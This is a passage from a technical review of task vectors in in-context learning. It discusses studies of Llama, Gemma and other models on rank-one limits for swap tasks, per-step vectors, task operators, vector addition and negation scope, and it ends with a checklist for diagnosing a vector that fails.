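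Llama 3.1 8B tended to be more accurate on tasks with higher decodability. So did Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Patching in the average hidden state for the correct task improved performance by up to about 14 per cent on easily decoded tasks. The improvement was only about 2 per cent on tasks such as XOR (exclusive or), whose hidden states overlapped with those from prompts with random answers. During the training of OLMo 7B, decodability and accuracy rose together, but more gradually than in the small transformer.

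If early layers encode the task, training them further should help most. The table compares several ways of improving Llama 3.1 8B, all tested with four demonstrations.

| Change | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy (%) | Logic: decodability | Logic: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5 | 0.43 | 26.2 |
| Train the first 10 layers | 0.95 | 69.4 | 0.85 | 90.2 |
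| Train the last 10 layers | 0.68 | 33.9 | 0.43 | 66.3 |
| Use a more informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4 | 0.90 | 57.2 |

Training the early layers clearly worked better, but the table shows that both encoding and decoding can limit performance. The prompt made the tasks at least as decodable as training the early layers did, but it raised accuracy on parts of speech by only 9 points. Training the last layers raised accuracy on logic by 40 points without changing decodability, which it couldn't affect because decodability was measured on hidden states from earlier layers. Training the early layers may therefore improve more than the encoding.

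### How far the results carry over

Small models can show what a task vector could be, but not what it is in a large model. They are trained on separate tasks with known frequencies, whereas ordinary text doesn't come with a list of tasks. Even on some artificial tasks, hidden states don't separate into a task part and a token part. Yan, Yang and Zhong found this in a model trained on sequences in which brackets from a hidden balanced string were scattered among random tokens. To predict the next bracket, the model had to keep track of the whole string so far.

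The researchers also looked for the two modes in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On familiar tasks such as antonyms, hidden states moved towards the right task vector as demonstrations accumulated. On strange variants of those tasks, they stayed nearly at right angles to the task vectors, except in Gemma 3 4B. The right angles are weak evidence by themselves, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, and the researchers didn't repeat their subtraction experiments in these models.

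When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was given statements by one of three personas, the weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. Nobody can calculate the true posterior here, so the weights can't be checked against it. They resemble a posterior, but many other ways of accumulating evidence would produce a similar rise.

Mechanisms may also develop in a different order. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. In-context learning in those models therefore seems to start without the function-vector mechanism and improve as that mechanism develops. Function vectors also restored most of the accuracy in most of the 12 models the two researchers tested, but not in Pythia 2.8B, so even similarly trained models can differ.

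Ambiguous demonstrations would be a sharper test in large models. "Apple, cat → apple" fits both "give the first item" and "give the item that comes first alphabetically", while "dog, bee → dog" fits only the first rule. One decisive example after nine ambiguous ones should move the task vector most of the way to "first item" if the vector holds a posterior, but only about a tenth of the way if it is a plain average of the demonstrations.

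## Finding tasks that one vector cannot carry

Dong and colleagues conjecture that a task vector works like one blended demonstration. A mathematical version of this conjecture predicts which tasks such a vector can't convey.

### From many demonstrations to one

The mathematics concerns a simplified transformer with linear attention, which weights earlier tokens by a plain dot product and leaves out the softmax. Dong and colleagues gave it linear regression problems, with a blank token between each input x_i and output y_i to stand for the arrow. They showed that training can settle on a solution in which the first layer does two things. It joins each input to its output, and it fills each arrow with a weighted sum of all the pairs:

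x* = β_1 · x_1 + … + β_n · x_n

y* = β_1 · y_1 + … + β_n · y_n

The arrow's hidden state is then the pair (x*, y*), up to scaling, and later layers can use it like any other demonstration. If an experimenter moves that state into a prompt that contains only a query, it is the model's only demonstration.

In this theory, the blended pair is a spare copy. Small models did equally well with and without the blank tokens, and the blends helped only if training randomly deleted some tokens. When tokens are deleted and attention is limited to earlier tokens, the theory predicts larger weights for later demonstrations. Changing one demonstration at a time in a real language model altered the task vector in roughly this pattern. The theory would also explain why some task vectors project to likely answers, since y* is a blend of answers.

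### Why one pair can't represent a swap

For a query x, linear attention adds up the demonstrations' outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. Leaving out a constant, the prediction is

y_1(x_1 · x) + y_2(x_2 · x) + … + y_n(x_n · x)

With only the blended pair, this becomes

y*(x* · x)

The part in brackets is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of y*. A map whose outputs all lie on one line like this has rank one.

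Suppose the task is to swap e1 = (1, 0) and e2 = (0, 1). Two separate demonstrations give e2(e1 · x) + e1(e2 · x), which turns e1 into e2 and e2 into e1. This map has rank two because its outputs point in two directions. Blending the demonstrations equally gives x* = y* = e1 + e2 = (1, 1). The prediction is then (1, 1) for either query, a tie between the two answers. If the weights are positive but unequal, the model gives the same answer to both queries, so it is right half the time.

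Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one map can turn x into y and y back into x only if y = x or y = −x. They therefore expect a task vector to work for copying, and for antonyms if words with opposite meanings have roughly opposite vectors.

### Swaps in language models

To test this, they combined ordinary tasks with their inverses, so a prompt might contain both "go → going" and "running → run". The table shows Llama-7B's percentage accuracy with ten demonstrations.

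| Task | Vector, first direction | Vector, reverse direction | Demonstrations, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| English and French | 84 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83 | 73 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100 | 98 |

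The vectors worked for each direction separately but lost much of their accuracy when a task included both. They kept most of their accuracy on copying and antonyms, as predicted. The French result is less informative because the model also did poorly with the demonstrations.

A serious objection to the linear theory is that real transformers are nonlinear and can do much that the theory rules out. If every prediction is a multiple of y*, only its size and sign can vary, so the model can give at most two different answers. It couldn't convert 26 lowercase letters to capitals, which Llama-7B did with 91 per cent accuracy. A nonlinear measure of similarity between x* and x wouldn't help, since it would only change the multiple. The real model must be using other knowledge, such as which capital goes with which letter. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not capture the complexity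 of real models. When they tested task vectors in their linear model, they used only rank-one problems, where the limit doesn't apply.

Yang and colleagues' finding that later layers process a task vector largely linearly doesn't support the theory, because it concerns how the output changes with the vector, whereas the rank-one limit is about changes with the query.

A blended demonstration could explain the failures on swaps without the linear algebra, but each vector may instead have encoded only one direction of the swap. Each came from a prompt that ended with its own query, such as "D →". By the layer where the experimenters copied the vector, it may have encoded "make this lowercase" rather than "swap the case". Such a vector would be right half the time on random letters. Dong and colleagues don't report separate results for new queries that match the old query's case and those that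 don't. A vector for one direction should succeed when the cases match and fail when they don't, while a blend should do about equally well on both. Antonyms can't distinguish these explanations, since "give the opposite" is the same instruction in both directions.

The comparison with a single demonstration is also only approximate. In Llama-13B, a task vector and one real demonstration gave almost the same accuracy on factual tasks (68.8 and 69.5 per cent), but on grammar tasks the vector reached 85.2 per cent and the demonstration 56.2. This may be because the vector blends ten examples, which together show the task more clearly than any one of them.

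If one vector contains too little, several might do better. Dong and colleagues inserted a different task vector at every arrow in prompts with one to four demonstrations. For swap tasks with four demonstrations, Llama-13B scored 67.2 per cent with no vector, 70.4 with a vector at the final arrow and 72.5 with one at every arrow. The extra vectors added only about one to two points on swaps, and less than one in Pythia-12B. They suggest that the earlier arrows matter less because only the final one can attend to the whole prompt. The prompts kept their real demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't test whether several vectors can convey a swap by themselves.

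### Tasks with several parts

A task vector can fail because noise obscures the information or because some of the information is missing. Tikhonov and colleagues looked for missing information in multi-step tasks. They built a collection of 3,096 tasks with 30 examples each, which covers far more kinds of task than earlier studies did.

In Llama-3-8B, a single vector was enough to turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water" and to classify World Cup results as sports. But when the task was to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with the vector repeated the items in various orders, and when the task was to label the parts of speech in a sentence, it repeated the sentence. With demonstrations, it produced correctly formatted labels for both tasks. Both require the model to alternate between copying an item and labelling it, and a single vector inserted at the start may not be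 enough for that.

Their main experiment used the task of converting car descriptions to JSON, where the arrow's hidden state hadn't helped. Each output listed a colour, a city and a model, in that order. They took hidden states from tokens inside the last demonstration's output and inserted them at the matching tokens of a new output, with the correct text up to that point already in place. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

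| Token to predict | No vector | Vector from the arrow | Vector from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The field names are the same in every example, so a vector could restore them just by containing the word. The values are better evidence because they differ from car to car. In one case, the hidden state from just before "green" in the demonstration made the language model write "gray", which was the right colour for the new car. Hidden states from the same punctuation mark before the city and before the car's model did not. It therefore seems that the vector specifies that the colour comes next, and that later layers find the colour in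 the description.

The comparison favours the matching vectors, because the experimenters inserted each one right before the token it was meant to produce, while the arrow's vector was meant to affect the whole output. They also took every vector from layer 15, which they had chosen using other tasks. But the pattern is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that a model forms vectors for later parts of an answer only when it reaches them.

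### Output templates spread over the demonstrations

Cheng and Zhang go further and argue that no single position holds the task. They tested eight tasks in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, giving it prompts with five demonstrations of one task and patching in hidden states from a prompt for another task. Their single-token patches never made the model switch tasks. When they replaced the hidden states of all the demonstrations' answers at layer 8 of 28, however, the model switched from repeating a word to capitalising it 94 per cent of the time. Replacing only the hidden states of the demonstrations' inputs had no effect.

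The effect required replacing nearly all the answer tokens. Replacing up to seven of about 19 tokens caused a switch at most 1 per cent of the time, replacing ten did so 10 per cent of the time, and replacing all of them did so 90 per cent of the time, averaged over three pairs of tasks. Substituting random activations had no effect. The demonstrations' answers therefore seem to contain overlapping copies of the task information, which also fits Zheng and colleagues' local task vectors.

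Hendel and colleagues did change the task by patching one hidden state, but they patched a different token. Cheng and Zhang tried the last token of the final demonstration, a separator and the first token of the query, but not the last token of the prompt, where Hendel and colleagues took and inserted their vectors. After a change to one demonstration, later tokens can still attend to the others, whereas patching the last token changes the hidden state after the model has combined the demonstrations' information.

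Other differences explain less. The demonstrations in the prompt are an unlikely explanation because Hendel and colleagues' vectors also overrode conflicting demonstrations. Model size is unlikely too, since their smallest model had 2.8 billion weights. Cheng and Zhang suggest that function vectors work because averaging over prompts captures the spread-out information, but they also averaged their own single-token patches over ten prompts. Their model's instruction training and longer answers could still matter, and patching the last token in their setup would show how much.

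They also conclude that the demonstrations' answers encode a template for the output, such as "one word" or "word, space, word", rather than an abstract task. Their evidence includes the failed transfers between "5" and "five", and that only seven of 56 pairs of tasks transferred at least half the time. But many of these pairs make poor tests. Capitalisation transferred perfectly into prompts about doubling numbers, while doubling never transferred into capitalisation prompts. Cheng and Zhang suggest that capitalisation has a more general template. A simpler explanation is that capitalising "5" leaves it unchanged, so copying the query would count as success, whereas a word can't be doubled as a number. Similarly, many ordinary words have no antonym.

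They also found that "repeat the word" transferred perfectly into a task that repeats a word a given number of times, but only when that number was two. They concluded that the template fixes the number of tokens. But when the number is two, both tasks have the same correct output, so the model could succeed without any transfer. So the evidence that task information is spread over the answers is stronger than the evidence that it consists of templates.

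### Scaling each head as well as adding to it

A fixed vector adds the same thing for every query. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, replace it with an intervention that also depends on what each attention head gets from the query. They start by splitting a head's output in a prompt with demonstrations into two parts:

u = w · u′ + b

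Here b is what the head copies from the demonstrations, weighted by its attention to them. The term u′ is the output the head would have if it could attend only to the other tokens, and w is the share of attention it actually gives those tokens. The formula is exact because hiding the demonstrations spreads all the attention over the remaining tokens.

For example, suppose a head gives 40 per cent of its attention to the query part of the prompt, with u′ = (2, 0) and b = (0.3, 0.9). Its output is 0.4 × (2, 0) + (0.3, 0.9) = (1.1, 0.9). Adding b to an ordinary zero-shot run would give (2.3, 0.9), in which the query's contribution is 2.5 times as large as it should be.

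To build a task operator, Xiong and colleagues average w and b over 32 prompts. They do this separately for every head and for each fixed token in the query's template, and use shared averages for the query's content and for generated tokens. In a zero-shot run, they multiply each head's output by its average w and add its average b. The table shows percentage accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B with eight demonstrations.

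| Task | No demonstrations | Demonstrations | Vector from a hidden state | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.6 | 71.1 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Uppercase | 0.0 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a sequence | 0.0 | 48.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 |
| Remove duplicates | 0.0 | 37.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 37.9 | 80.1 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 75.8 |

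The operator nearly matched the demonstrations on most of these tasks and did far better than either vector on the last three. On two harder reasoning tests, where demonstrations hardly helped this model, the operator didn't help either.

An operator for this model stores about 132,000 numbers for each token position it covers, compared with 4,096 for a task vector, and it acts on many more tokens, so the gains don't come from scaling alone. With the full operator, Qwen3-4B reversed 39.1 per cent of sequences correctly, compared with 7.8 per cent when the operator acted only on the template tokens. Most of the improvement on that task therefore came from also changing the query's content and the output tokens. Tikhonov and colleagues similarly needed a vector at each step.

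Xiong and colleagues also tested scaling and addition separately on the template tokens. Translation accuracy was 67.2 per cent with both and zero with either one alone. A fixed vector can still convey translation, since a single hidden state scored 43.8 per cent in the same model. Addition alone lowered accuracy on maths problems from 74.5 per cent without intervention to 34.9 per cent, so adding fixed vectors at every head seems to damage the model. Scaling is probably essential when intervening on every head at once, but may not be otherwise. In Qwen3-8B, an ordinary function vector removed duplicates correctly 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent for the operator, so a fixed vector can carry that task in at least one model.

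Operators might fail on arbitrary categories, where the model has to find the demonstrations that match the query. In a normal run, b depends on which demonstrations a head attends to, which can depend on the query, but averaging b removes that dependence. Xiong and colleagues' eight tasks don't include an arbitrary-category task.

### Adding vectors together

If each vector represents one operation, adding two might produce a vector for the combined task. Todd and colleagues found that sums of function vectors could, to some extent, trigger tasks that combine simpler ones.

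Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, tested adding task vectors in models that take images as well as text. They extracted vectors for single attributes of objects, such as colour and material, and added them for tasks that involved two attributes. Averaged over ten pairs of attributes in generated scenes, the 8-billion-parameter IDEFICS model reached 67 per cent accuracy with the summed vectors, 69 per cent with vectors extracted from the combined task, and 39 per cent with sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors. The random sums are a useful control because they should also contain whatever the attribute vectors have in common, such as the answer format.

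Addition also worked for some sets of three attributes. The sum reached 96 per cent for colour, size and material, compared with 86 for the extracted vector, but 52 per cent for shape, colour and position, compared with 77. Addition was less reliable in the other two models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, the sum for shape and colour scored 50 per cent and the extracted vector 73.

The summed and extracted vectors had cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.83 in the middle layers of IDEFICS. But random sums had similarities of 0.62 to 0.71, so most of the resemblance comes from content that all the vectors share. The difference in accuracy is better evidence that the right parts combine by addition.

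Attributes are a favourable case because a model can handle them in any order. Adding task vectors discards order, since v_1 + v_2 equals v_2 + v_1. "Double the number, then add one" turns 3 into 7, while "add one, then double" turns it into 8. The two tasks would have the same summed vector, so the model would need other information to tell them apart. Swapping the case of letters raises a similar problem, because adding a vector for uppercase to one for lowercase doesn't specify which applies to which letter.

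### Negation in new sentences

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tests whether vectors can convey a rule about sentence structure. The sentences come from reviews, and the word combinations in the test differ from those in the demonstrations. One task is to find the negation word, and the other is to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often".

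They scored only sentences that the model had handled correctly with ten demonstrations. With the best vectors, GPT-J found the negation word about 90 per cent of the time and Qwen3-4B about 80 per cent. Accuracy in finding the scope of the negation ranged from zero to about 50 per cent, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the answer format.

The vectors could have succeeded on negation words just by favouring a likely answer, because the dataset included only "not", "no" and "n't". Vectors that overwrote the whole hidden state worked best on this task in late layers, where the model has little chance to retrieve anything from the sentence. This suggests that these vectors supplied the answer word itself.

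The scope is different for every sentence, so the model has to work it out from the query. The vectors did poorly even when the model had to give only the last word of the scope, so long answers aren't the only difficulty. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may not fully learn scope from the demonstrations. With demonstrations, GPT-J gave the last word correctly only 24.5 per cent of the time and Qwen3-4B 32.6 per cent. Testing the vectors only on the sentences the model got right makes the comparison fairer, but some of those answers could be lucky guesses that no task vector would reproduce.

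### Diagnosing a vector that fails

These checks help to separate a poor extraction from a task that one vector can't convey.

1. Test the model with demonstrations. If it can't do the task then, a failed vector reveals nothing about vectors.
2. Rule out a badly chosen layer, token or strength.
3. Average over more prompts, or put more demonstrations in each. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that vectors for the same task varied less as the number of demonstrations grew. If either change helps, noise was probably part of the problem. If accuracy levels off well below the score with demonstrations, some information is probably missing.
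4. Score the form and the content of answers separately, to check whether the vector conveys only the kind of answer.
5. For a task with several cases, such as a swap, compare new queries that match the source prompt's query with those that don't. A large difference means that the vector represents one case rather than the whole task.
6. For long answers, insert a separate vector at each step. If this works, the model forms the task information as it writes.
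7. Patch all the demonstrations' answers at once. If this changes the task when the last token doesn't, the model hasn't gathered what it needs in one place.
8. Let the intervention depend on the query, using a task operator or a fitted matrix like Kwon and colleagues'. To show that dependence on the query is what was missing, compare it with fixed vectors inserted at the same places.
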